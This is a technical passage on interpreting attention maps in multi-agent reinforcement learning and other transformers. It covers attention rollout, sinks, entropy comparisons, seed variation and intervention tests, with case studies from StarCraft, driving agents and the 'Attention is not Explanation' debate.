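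Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, extends this calculation to any number of layers and allows for residual connections. It usually averages the heads in each layer and assumes that half of each token comes from attention and half from the residual connection. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two layers' attention maps and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged, the rollout is

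$$R=\tfrac12\,(A_2+I)\cdot\tfrac12\,(A_1+I)$$

The agent's row of $R$ gives the ally 0.21 and the opponent 0.27, with the rest going to the agent itself. The 50–50 split is an assumption, however, and changing it can reverse the order:

| Share of each token kept by the residual connection | Ally | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

In a real network, the split varies with the token, the layer and the game state. Rollout also uses attention weights without value vectors, so a sink can absorb much of the total. It has no negative numbers, so it can't show cancellation. Mudarisov and colleagues list it among the methods that operate in the range where sinks are most disruptive. Using the lengths of contributions instead of attention weights accounts for the value vectors but still can't show cancellation.

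Mixing also affects which rows to examine. UPDeT's ally rows don't affect the action in the second and last layer, but they can in the first, because they change the ally tokens that the enemy rows use in the second. STAIRS-Former has three rounds of attention, so its final column labels show even less reliably where information came from.

### What no attention map shows

An attention map doesn't show how large the attention output is compared with the token's previous vector, which the residual connection adds back. If the agent's token has a norm of 10 and attention adds a vector with a norm of 0.5, the entire heatmap describes an update 5% as large as the token's previous vector. That update may still be decisive if later layers are sensitive to it, but readers should know its size. Kobayashi and colleagues later extended their measure to include the residual connection and the normalisation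 step that follows it.

The map also leaves out the feed-forward network. This network can combine information that attention has already brought in, though it can't fetch more from other tokens. If the agent's token holds the distance and health of two opponents, the feed-forward network could work out which one the agent can kill before it has to retreat. The attention map would look the same whether or not the network did this.

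A chess network's feed-forward layers can represent relationships between pieces that a comparison of attention maps could miss. *Chessformer* (2026) trained a second model to break down a chess network's feed-forward activations into separate features. Many features corresponded to tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) decomposed both the feed-forward and attention layers of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, to explain its tactical play.

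### What to compute and print

A paper that prints a raw heatmap can add the following for each agent, using the same saved states:

1. **The rows that reach the action.** Say which output tokens the policy uses, and show their rows.
2. **Contributions.** Beside each attention weight, print the length of what the token adds and its contribution weight. Calculate these after the output matrix and any later scaling. Contribution weights can cover all heads in a layer at once, so a head with a tiny output doesn't count as much as a dominant one, as it would in a simple average.
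3. **Possible sinks.** Average each token's weight over many states, and give the norm of its value vector relative to the median token's. Check whether its weight stays high when enemies appear, die or move out of range, and whether its value vector changes with the state. Then print the map and its entropy both with and without the suspected sinks.
4. **Layers.** Show each layer separately. If the paper also uses rollout, state the assumed residual share and show whether the order of allies and opponents survives a different one.
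5. **The size of each update.** Give the norm of what attention adds and of what the feed-forward network adds, relative to the norm of the token they update.

Most of this check needs no new training or extra games, and it can quickly rule out some weak claims. If an opponent has 80% of the weight in the new agent's attention map but contributes almost nothing to any head's output, the high weight is poor evidence that the agent uses information about that opponent.

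A large contribution is better evidence than a high weight, but it doesn't show that the agent relies on the token. The first and last action tokens in π0.5 contributed more than average, yet when Zheng and colleagues removed them from attention or set their value vectors to zero, the success rate over 250 episodes changed by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing their value vectors with ones from another observation lowered success by 3 to 7 points, while doing the same to two tokens near the start of the sequence lowered it by 28 points. Part of that gap may arise because the robot carries out only the first five actions before planning again, so it never performs the last one. Contributions measure what a token adds to a layer's output, and only changing the network or its inputs can show whether the agent would have acted differently without that token.

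## Compare the two agents' maps on equal terms

Two agents' attention maps can differ for reasons unrelated to how well the agents represent other players. How sharp a map looks also depends on the states, the layer, the head, the number of tokens and chance in training. A fair comparison keeps as many of these as possible the same for both agents, with the remaining choices made before anyone has seen the maps.

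### Give both agents the same states

An agent's play affects which states it encounters. A strong StarCraft agent kills enemies early and then spends much of the battle facing one or two survivors, which may get large shares of the attention because few other tokens are left. If each agent's map is made from its own battles, the stronger agent's map may be sharper for this reason alone.

Researchers can compare the two agents on equal terms by saving a set of observations and running both networks on all of them. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a fixed set of inputs to compare agents for Atari games. They estimated how much each object on the screen contributed to the network's output, rather than using attention weights, but the same reasoning applies to both methods. If the inputs stay fixed,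 any change in the measurements must come from the network.

The comparison also depends on which agent played the saved battles. The old agent may rarely reach the states in the new agent's battles, so its map for those states would be weak evidence of how it normally plays. Taking half the states from each agent's battles and reporting the two halves separately shows whether the difference between the maps holds in both. Agents with memory also need the earlier observations from the same battle, in order, because their history tokens depend on them.

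The number of episodes also needs checking. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026), which trained simulated members of a social network, compared average maps from growing numbers of samples with a reference map from 10,000 samples, and settled on 200 episodes, or 4,000 time steps. The same check works for other games, which may need more or fewer episodes. Each episode should count as one observation in the error bars, because neighbouring time steps are too similar to count separately.

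### Compare the same rows, layers and tokens

Both maps should show rows that feed into the action. If one network is deeper, as STAIRS-Former is compared with HiSSD, its middle layers have no exact counterpart in the other. Comparing the last layers at least uses the maps closest to the decision, and printing the other layers' maps lets readers see whether the choice of layer matters.

The two networks may also have different tokens. Suppose the new agent gives 0.5 of its attention to a history token and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to three opponents. The old agent has no history token and gives the same opponents 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The new agent's row looks sharper because its normalised entropy is slightly lower, 0.84 against 0.86. If we drop the history token and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, the two rows are identical. A paper can report the results with and without the history token, and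 the weight that token had. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of language models, includes a similar check that keeps only the first 256 positions and rescales their weights.

### Avoid the entropy traps

Raw entropy tends to be higher when there are more tokens, and dividing by the maximum can reverse a comparison. In both of these rows, the top token has a weight of 0.7 and the others share the rest equally:

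| Tokens | Weight on each other token | Entropy | Maximum entropy | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 1.27 | 2.30 | 0.55 |

The four-token row is sharper by raw entropy, and the ten-token row is sharper by normalised entropy. Both results are correct, so a paper comparing agents with different token counts can make either agent's attention look sharper by reporting only one measure.

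Normalising doesn't remove the effect of token count either. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proved that if the attention scores stay within fixed limits, every weight must shrink towards zero as the number of tokens grows. Suppose one opponent has a score of 3 and every other token has a score of 0. The opponent's weight is 0.87 with 4 tokens, 0.69 with 10 and 0.29 with 50. The normalised entropy rises from 0.38 to 0.56 to 0.86, although the head distinguishes the opponent from the rest equally well each time.

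Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise is Not Enough*, call this attention dilution and argue that it harms networks that guide many agents through crowded maps. *Multi-Agent Inverted Transformer for Flight Trajectory Prediction* (2025) plots entropy against the number of aircraft in the scene. This is a good way to compare two networks because readers can check the gap at each token count. The paper describes the lower-entropy network's attention as more interpretable, but the plot shows only that the attention is more concentrated.

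The order of averaging also matters. Suppose the new agent always puts 0.85 of its attention on the nearest of four units and 0.05 on each of the others, and each unit is nearest a quarter of the time. The old agent puts 0.55 on one fixed unit and 0.15 on each of the others.

| Agent | Average of the entropies | Entropy of the average map |
|---|---|---|
| New: attention follows the nearest unit | 0.42 | 1.00 |
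| Old: attention stays on one unit | 0.85 | 0.85 |

These are normalised entropies. The new agent's attention is much sharper in every state, but its average map is perfectly even, so a printed average would make the old agent look more focused. Averaging over heads first, as *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* does within each layer, can cause the same problem. Taking the entropy of each row in each head and then averaging avoids it.

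The entropy of an average map is never lower than the average of the individual maps' entropies. The difference between them measures how much the attention moves from state to state. It is zero for the old agent here and 0.58 for the new one. Jeon and colleagues argue that STAIRS-Former is effective because its attention changes, and they could use this difference to compare its attention shifts with HiSSD's over thousands of states.

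### Train several seeds

Agents from separate training runs (seeds) of the same method can play equally well and still have different attention maps, so a difference between two methods' maps is meaningful only if it is larger than the usual difference between seeds of one method.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured this in small language models by training 26 designs, most of them 50 times. They ran 100 prompts through each model and matched every head with the most similar head in the same layer of a model trained from another seed. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable. The vectors that the residual connections carry forward were more stable than the heads, so networks can arrive at similar internal information through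 different attention patterns.

Researchers also can't match heads by position. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous word in a family of language models. These heads tended to appear at a similar point in training, but in different places from seed to seed. So head 2 in one agent may not correspond to head 2 in another, even if both come from the same code.

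Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found a similar effect in policies. They trained 100 networks to copy the same expert in a small taxi game, and 82 of them behaved identically on a five-job task. Yet a gradient-based measure ranked the inputs differently in different networks, although the rankings shown in the paper are fairly similar and all put the same input first. When the task grew to seven jobs, the chance of finishing ranged from 0 to 1 across five of the policies. If policies with identical behaviour can depend on their inputs differently, a difference between two agents' maps may be unrelated to a difference in their scores.

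### Choose heads before looking

A network with many heads will often contain one that looks meaningful by luck. Suppose each head has a 10% chance of appearing to follow the weakest enemy, independently of the others. The chance that at least one head appears to do so is 47% with six heads and over 99% with 48. Comparing the new agent's best-looking head with an average over the old agent's heads would make the comparison even worse.

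One solution is to report every head. *VISTA* (2026), which trains agents to point sensors at objects in orbit, does this by correlating each head's attention weights with features of the task, such as whether an object is visible. If there are too many heads to print, researchers can write down a rule, such as "the head with the most weight on enemies in range", use it to choose a head from each agent on one set of episodes, and report that head's results on other episodes. They need to repeat the selection with the same rule for each new seed.

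### Role-based attention in StarCraft

Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, compared trained agents with and without attention in SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft test bed. Each team had a Marine in the "Strike" role, a Marauder in "Vanguard" and a Medivac (a healing unit) in "Support". In the full design, the agent's own token attends separately to allies and enemies, and each unit's token includes a role label. Before this attention step, a mixing block lets the tokens within each group exchange information.

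Hong trained five versions with five seeds each:

| Version | Role labels | Policies | Win rate, ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention network | Yes | One per role | 79.4% ± 3.3 |
| Attention without the mixing block | Yes | One per role | 65.6% ± 10.4 |
| Full attention network without labels | No | One shared | 65.4% ± 8.7 |
| Plain network | Yes | One per role | 48.0% ± 15.5 |
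| Plain network without labels | No | One per role | 46.4% ± 4.9 |

The plain networks take the whole observation as one vector. Attention clearly helped in these three-against-three battles, although up to a third of the 31-point gap between the labelled versions may come from how the plain network handles empty ally slots. The effect of labels on the attention network is harder to judge, because Hong removed the labels and merged the three policies at the same time.

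To compare attention, Hong averaged the weight that each role gives to each ally over the five seeds of the full version:

| Agent | Weight on Strike | Weight on Vanguard | Weight on Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | – | 0.473 ± 0.072 | 0.527 ± 0.072 |
| Vanguard | 0.565 ± 0.203 | – | 0.435 ± 0.203 |
| Support | 0.633 ± 0.200 | 0.367 ± 0.200 | – |

Each agent has only two allies and its attention weights sum to 1, so each row contains only one independent number. An even split would be 0.5 and 0.5.

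Hong calls this matrix concentrated and role-specific, and reports a standard deviation among its entries of 0.246. But the six weights in the table have a standard deviation of only 0.087. One gets 0.246 by also counting the three blank diagonal cells as zeros:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.473^2+0.527^2+0.565^2+0.435^2+0.633^2+0.367^2}{9}-\left(\frac{3}{9}\right)^2}=0.246$$

On that measure, perfectly even attention would score 0.236. Hong says the measure is zero for even attention. The paper's conference poster gives a formula that leaves out the diagonal, but that formula doesn't produce 0.246 from these weights. Averaging over seeds can't explain the gap either. It could have flattened the matrix, since different seeds may prefer different allies, but the variation between seeds in the table implies that the average standard deviation within a single seed is at most about 0.19.

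The ratio between the attention network's standard deviation and the plain network's also means little, because the two matrices must be scaled or arranged differently. Hong estimated the plain network's "attention" to each role from gradients and found a standard deviation of 0.055, which makes the attention network look 4.5 times as concentrated. If the gradient matrix had rows that sum to 1 and zeros on the diagonal, like the attention matrix, its standard deviation would be at least 0.236.

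Five seeds are also too few to establish which ally each role attends to more. The Vanguard's average weight on Strike is 0.065 above an even split, but the standard error is 0.09. The average weights for the other two roles are also within 1.5 standard errors of an even split.

Hong's results show that such a preference can easily reverse. Strike seemed to attend mostly to Vanguard with three seeds, but with five it favoured Support in four of them, as Hong had predicted from the roles. Hong concludes that "a 3-seed routing claim is not a claim". Four out of five is still weak evidence, since a fair coin has a 19% chance of landing heads at least four times in five tosses. However, Hong also found the same four-out-of-five result in nine-against-nine battles.

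The version without the mixing block is the best test of whether sharper attention goes with better play. Its win rate was 14 percentage points lower than the full version's, yet its attention was at least as concentrated, at 0.286 against 0.246. If Hong included the diagonal in both figures, the standard deviations among the real weights are about 0.20 without the block and 0.09 with it. A reader who judged the two agents by sharpness would therefore pick the weaker one. Its Strike agents also preferred Vanguard in four of five seeds, the opposite of the full version. Removing the block also makes the network smaller, so the change in attention may not be what lowered the win rate.

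### A common scale for networks without attention

A plain network has no attention weights, so comparing it with an attention network requires a measure that works for both. Hong used occlusion, setting one ally's token to zero and measuring how much the policy's action probabilities changed.

In the full version, the correlation between the effects of occlusion and the attention weights was 0.976 after Hong rescaled each row to sum to 1, and 0.655 without rescaling. The higher figure needs care because, with two allies, the second number in each rescaled row is 1 minus the first, so only half the cells hold independent values. If the correlation also includes the zeros on the diagonal, those cells agree automatically and raise it further.

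Rescaling also discards the size of the effect. Suppose blanking each of its two allies changes one agent's policy by 0.2 and 0.1, and another's by 0.002 and 0.001. Rescaling turns both rows into 0.67 and 0.33, although the second agent barely responds to its allies. The two correlations are consistent with the weights being a good guide to which of two allies matters more to a given agent, but a weaker guide to how much either one matters.

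Hong reports occlusion results for the plain network from nine-against-nine battles. The largest effects were about 70 times those in the attention network, and the ally slot with the most influence varied between seeds. That suggests the plain network had not learned a consistent response to roles. But at this size the plain network won only 6% of its battles and the attention network 11%, so this compares two agents that nearly always lose. Comparing them in three-against-three battles, where both had learned to win a fair share, would be more informative.

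### Driving agents trained with different rewards

Token counts matter even more when researchers add up attention by category. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) compared three driving agents with the same network design and training data. The basic agent's reward consisted only of penalties for colliding, leaving the road and running red lights. The minimal agent also got a reward for following its route. The complete agent's reward added terms for comfort, speed and keeping a safe time gap to other vehicles.

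The network reads 280 tokens, and 200 of them are points on the road. These are the complete agent's average shares over 50 recorded traffic scenes, with the figure for traffic lights obtained by subtraction:

| Category | Tokens | Share of attention | Attention relative to an even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road points | 200 | 52.1% | 0.73 |
| Traffic lights | 25 | about 21% | about 2.3 |
| Planned route | 10 | 16.4% | 4.6 |
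| Other road users | 40 | 5.6% | 0.39 |
| The agent's own vehicle | 5 | about 5% | 2.8 |

The road receives the most attention in total, but the route receives the most per token and other road users the least. Some of the slots for other road users may be empty in quiet traffic, which would lower their per-token figure. Benabdelouahad and colleagues report that when there was danger, each token for another road user received five to eight times as much attention as a road token. That result comes from one scene, in which the complete agent's attention to other road users was already 14.4% in calm phases, far above its overall average of 5.6%.

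The attention shares differ in the way the rewards would suggest. Route tokens received 7.1% of the attention in the basic agent, which had no reward for following the route, and 33.5% in the minimal agent. But the basic agent's figure comes from only three scenes, and the attention analysis covers only one training run per reward. The agents also drove differently, so even in the same scene they soon faced different situations. The runs shared a starting seed, and Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue from this that only the reward can explain the differences. But a shared seed doesn't show how much the maps would vary if one trained the same agent again.

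The claim about caution relies on an average over selected scenes. In 16 of 26 scenes, the complete agent paid more attention to other road users in calm phases than the minimal agent did, by an average of 151%. That average leaves out the 10 scenes where the difference was absent or reversed. If the two agents were equally likely to pay more attention in each scene, the complete agent would still do so in 16 or more scenes about one time in six.

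Their analysis of time steps is more useful for other researchers. The correlation between collision risk and attention to other road users was 0.088 when they pooled all time steps, but 0.291 when they calculated it within each scene and averaged the results. Pooling can hide a link that exists within each scene, because scenes differ in their usual levels of risk and attention. The second figure also leaves out 19 scenes where risk hardly changed, which may explain part of the increase.

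In the same study, the entropy of the complete agent's attention over the five categories rose slightly in dangerous phases, from 1.77 to 1.80 bits, because attention shifted from the largest category, the road, to a small one, other road users. If better attention were defined as lower entropy, this response to danger would count as a loss of focus, even though it seems like sharper focus.

### Networks built to have sparse attention

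Some designs force attention to be sparse, so that many weights are exactly zero. In the first section's example, the four scores were 1, 0, 3 and 2, and softmax gave the top token a weight of 0.64. A common alternative, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from the scores and sets any negative results to zero. From the same scores, it gives the top token a weight of 1 and the others 0. The normalised entropy falls from 0.68 to 0, although the network has learned nothing new.

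*S2RL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds sparsemax to StarCraft agents. The paper shows one scene in which ordinary attention spreads over many units while sparse attention picks out the two nearest enemies. However, the sparse branch only guides training, and an ordinary softmax branch chooses the actions, so a map from the sparse branch doesn't show how the acting branch distributes its attention. The fair comparison would be between softmax maps from agents trained with and without the sparse branch.

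Adding the sparse branch did improve play. On one very hard map, a standard method that learned almost nothing by itself won about 80% of battles with S2RL added. Luo and colleagues also compared S2RL with agents that had only the softmax branch, and that comparison is better evidence for the sparse branch than the heatmaps are. They tested each agent on the map it had trained on, so the results don't show whether sparse attention helps in unfamiliar battles.

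Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, did test this, using ten video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Their network learns to switch off individual attention weights, and an extra training loss pushes it to keep only 5% of the possible paths from input to output. The sharpness of its maps is largely a setting that the researchers chose, so the useful evidence is the agent's return on levels it has never seen. These are average returns over ten seeds for two of the games:

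| Game | Levels | Ordinary attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | Training | 5.33 | 13.24 |
| Dodgeball | Unseen | 3.85 | 10.95 |
| Maze | Training | 5.78 | 9.77 |
| Maze | Unseen | 4.88 | 5.41 |

Sparse attention nearly tripled the return on unseen levels in Dodgeball, where an agent mostly needs to react to what is near it. In Maze, where the whole layout matters, the gain was small. Horsch and colleagues also varied the fraction of paths the network could keep, and every level of sparsity they tried helped in Dodgeball, while Maze benefited much less. Varying sparsity tests its effect on play far more directly than comparing the two agents' attention maps does.

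It is less clear that the agents improved by learning to ignore details specific to the training levels. Returns on the training levels rose too, and the gap between training and unseen levels widened in eight of the ten games, so much of the gain may come from learning the games better overall. The return on unseen levels rose from 72% to 83% of the return on training levels in Dodgeball, but fell from 84% to 55% in Maze.

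## Change the attention weights and see whether the decision changes

To test whether an agent's decision depends on its attention weights, a researcher can keep the observation fixed, change those weights inside the network, and compare the action probabilities before and after. If the new agent's bright cell on opponent 1 affects its decision, moving that weight elsewhere should change what the agent does.

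### Four ways to intervene

This table applies four interventions to the head from the first section's example:

| Change | Weights on agent, ally, opponent 1, opponent 2 | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09, 0.03, 0.64, 0.24 | (1.1, 1.2) |
| Swap the two opponents' weights | 0.09, 0.03, 0.24, 0.64 | (−0.1, 1.6) |
| Make all weights equal | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Block the connection to opponent 1 | 0.24, 0.09, 0, 0.67 | (−0.4, 1.6) |
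| Remove the head | – | (0, 0) |

Swapping or shuffling the weights in a row leaves the row exactly as sharp, so it tests whether the decision depends on which token gets which weight. With equal weights, the head still brings in an average of all the tokens, so this tests whether the decision depends on weighting some tokens more than others.

Attention knockout blocks a connection to test whether the decision depends on the information it carries. The researcher sets one score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that weight zero and scales up the rest. In the example, blocking opponent 1 raises opponent 2's weight from 0.24 to 0.67, so a changed action could come from losing opponent 1 or from the extra input about opponent 2. Zeroing the weight after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, but the row then sums to only 0.36, which never happened in training.

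Removing a head tests whether anything it adds matters, including its value vectors. Setting its output to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a common alternative of substituting the head's average output over a dataset.

### The dispute over "Attention is not Explanation"

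Language researchers argued about these tests in 2019, mostly using networks simpler than a transformer. In these networks, a recurrent encoder processed the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word that also reflected the surrounding words. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. They kept the rest of each trained network fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times per text. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the prediction. To measure that change, they used the total variation distance between the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

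$$\text{TVD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |p_a-q_a|$$

The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The search allowed a distance of at most 0.01 for classifying texts and 0.05 for answering questions.

In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the network still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace found similar alternatives for many texts in all their datasets. The main exception was hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in these notes were such strong evidence that the network had to attend to them.

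In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set selected weights to zero and rescaled the others, which has the same effect as knockout. In networks that averaged over sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. Removing that sentence still had more effect than removing a random one.

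They then removed items one by one, from the highest weight down, until the predicted class changed. If the weights ranked the items well, this should take few removals. But ranking items by gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each weight would affect the prediction, often took fewer. In every network with an encoder, the number of texts for which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number for which the attention ranking did.

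In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights did not come from the trained attention layer, and that the search could choose new weights separately for every text. They also argued that attention could provide one explanation without providing the only one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training networks whose attention weights were all equal. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On the diabetes notes, it was 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned ones. They dropped the two news datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight networks from different random seeds and found that, for the notes without diabetes, the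 attention weights already varied a lot between seeds.

They then trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $\hat y$ stands for the predictions and $\alpha$ for the attention weights of the adversary $a$ and the original $b$. KL measures how far apart the two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes them apart. Such networks existed for all four remaining datasets. They matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights, though Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had exaggerated how easily this could happen.

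To check whether the adversary's weights were equally informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them in a simpler network that processed each word separately. These are its F1 scores with three sets of fixed weights:

| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
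| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were much more useful in three of the four datasets, so they contained information about which words mattered. But a network could make the same predictions without them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one correctly describes how the network reached its prediction. They thought attention could provide plausible explanations, but warned against treating it as the one faithful account.

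*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) also objected that a trained network never produces Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, so nobody would be shown them as an explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that the trained adversary failed to produce different attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Chaszczewicz's 2023 review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, described the debate as still open, with conclusions that varied by task and test.

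### Which objections apply to policies

The objection to artificial weights is weaker when the question is whether a decision relies on a particular weight. If swapping the weights on opponents 1 and 2 changes no action probability, then the choice in that state did not depend on this head giving opponent 1 the larger weight, even if the policy would never have produced the swapped weights.

Artificial weights are a bigger problem when the action changes, because later layers may be reacting to an unfamiliar input rather than to the loss of information about opponent 1. Random or rule-based changes are better evidence of what usually happens than weights found by a search, because the search looks specifically for weights that have no effect.

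The full film reviews averaged 179 tokens, so the search could adjust about 178 independent weights to keep a single probability fixed. A STAIRS-Former agent in 3m has only eight tokens, so seven weights in each row of the attention matrix can vary independently, and its policy has several action values. It would therefore be more surprising than with the reviews if very different weights left all those values the same. But a search that could change every head and layer at once would again have many independent weights to adjust.

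Mixing of information between tokens is at least as serious a problem in policies as in text models. Blocking "opponent 1" in a policy's second layer can also remove information about an ally, because the first layer may have already mixed the two. Serrano and Smith found that predictions changed after fewer attention weights were removed when the encoder mixed in only nearby words, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention weights ranked the items by importance about as well as gradients, or better.

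The equal-weights check also applies, and it can be done during or after training. Iqbal and Sha trained an agent with equal weights, which shows whether the method needs selective attention. If the weights are instead made equal in an agent that has already learned to use selective attention, the check shows only whether that agent needs it. The agent could play worse after the change even if another agent trained with equal weights would play as well as it did before.

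In the STAIRS-Former figures, it is plausible that two agents attend to an injured ally in order to protect it. To show that this explanation is also faithful, one would have to change that attention and see whether the agents stop protecting the ally.

### Sharp attention that has no effect

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* directly compared equally sharp attention heads in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in a table from labelled examples. The version in the study has 18 layers, and three heads in each layer attend across the table's columns. In one task, the model had to predict $y=ab+c$ from columns *a*, *b* and *c*.

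In the first layer, Heads 0 and 2 had about equally sharp attention, each with a normalised entropy of about 0.22. Removing Head 2 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in any layer, while removing Head 0 had almost no effect. Sharpness alone could not have shown which of the two heads had the larger effect.

In the second task, the model had to predict the square of the sum of 50 columns. Removing Head 2 again had the largest effect, but in a much later layer. The paper concludes that sharp attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter, but the experiments support only the claim that it is not sufficient. Head 1's normalised entropy never fell below 0.61 in the layers where the paper reports entropy, yet removing that head in the second task changed the predictions by up to 0.035 standard deviations, more than removing Head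 0 did. Two artificial tasks are also too few to show how often equally sharp heads differ this much.

A token may not matter most in the layers where it gets the most attention, either. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained a single vector that made a language model reproduce a whole passage. Putting this vector in front of multiple-choice questions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one benchmark from about 62% to 41%, even though the original text was still there. The vector also became an attention sink, receiving 20% to 60% of the attention in some layers.

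Tarasov and colleagues used knockout to find where the vector was reducing accuracy. Blocking it in any one of the late layers that attended to it most had little effect. They then blocked it in a growing number of layers. When they started from the first layer, accuracy returned to normal after only several layers, but when they started from the last, it recovered only once they reached the early layers. The vector therefore reduced accuracy through the early layers, and the heavy attention to it in late layers was a side effect.

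The same procedure would work for a policy with several layers. If a figure shows heavy attention to opponent 1 in the last layer, a researcher can block that connection in each layer separately, and in larger and larger groups of layers, starting once from the first layer and once from the last.

### Separating sharpness from location

An intervention can also test sharpness and location separately. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that answer questions about images. These models generate extra vectors, called latent tokens, before answering. Some of the models attended to a narrower part of the image while generating the latent tokens than while answering.

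Guo and colleagues tested whether this narrower attention helped. They switched off the latent tokens and collected the questions that a model then got wrong but normally got right. As the model answered these questions, they changed its attention in the layers where the narrowing had been strongest. The total attention on the image stayed the same, and only its distribution changed:

- **Transplant:** the model's own pattern from when it generated the latent tokens.
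- **Equally sharp random control:** a pattern with the same entropy, at random places in the image.
- **Oracle:** attention on the part of the image that the question was about.

The table gives the percentage of these questions that each pattern made the model answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals. Guo and colleagues built the two MVH models, one of which had extra reinforcement learning. ILVR-Stage1 uses an earlier method.

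| Model | Questions | Transplant | Equally sharp random | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47 (33–62) | 42 (28–56) | 60 (46–73) |
| MVH-RL | 18 | 39 (17–61) | 33 (13–56) | 56 (33–78) |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36 (26–47) | 33 (23–44) | 49 (38–60) |

Random places did nearly as well as the places the model chose. The differences were 5, 6 and 3 percentage points, and the confidence interval for each included zero. Without this random control, the transplant would look like strong evidence that the model's own pattern picks out useful parts of the image. The samples are small, so the model's chosen places may still help somewhat.

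The oracle did best in all three models, which suggests that directing attention to the right place can help. It still failed on 40% to 51% of the questions, so attention on the image accounts for only part of what the latent tokens do.

It is also unclear how much the sharpness helped. The model got all of these questions wrong before the change, so anything that made it choose again would produce some correct answers. Guessing again among four options would get about 25% right, which is within the random control's interval for two of the three models. Another control that changed attention by a similar amount without sharpening it would help separate the effect of sharpness from the effect of any disturbance.

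### When a null result is misleading

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Biologists sometimes take attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links, then changed the top-ranked heads. The score measures how well one can predict which genes respond when researchers suppress another gene, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

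| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Equal weights in the top 5 heads | 0.704 |
| Equal weights in the top 10 heads | 0.703 |
| Remove the top 20 heads | 0.703 |
| Remove the top 50 heads | 0.701 |
| Remove 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Kendiukhov made attention equal in the heads that looked most meaningful, and this changed almost nothing. Removing random heads did slightly more harm. Kendiukhov also confirmed that the changes had taken effect inside the network, which rules out a programming error that left the weights untouched and would have given the same result.

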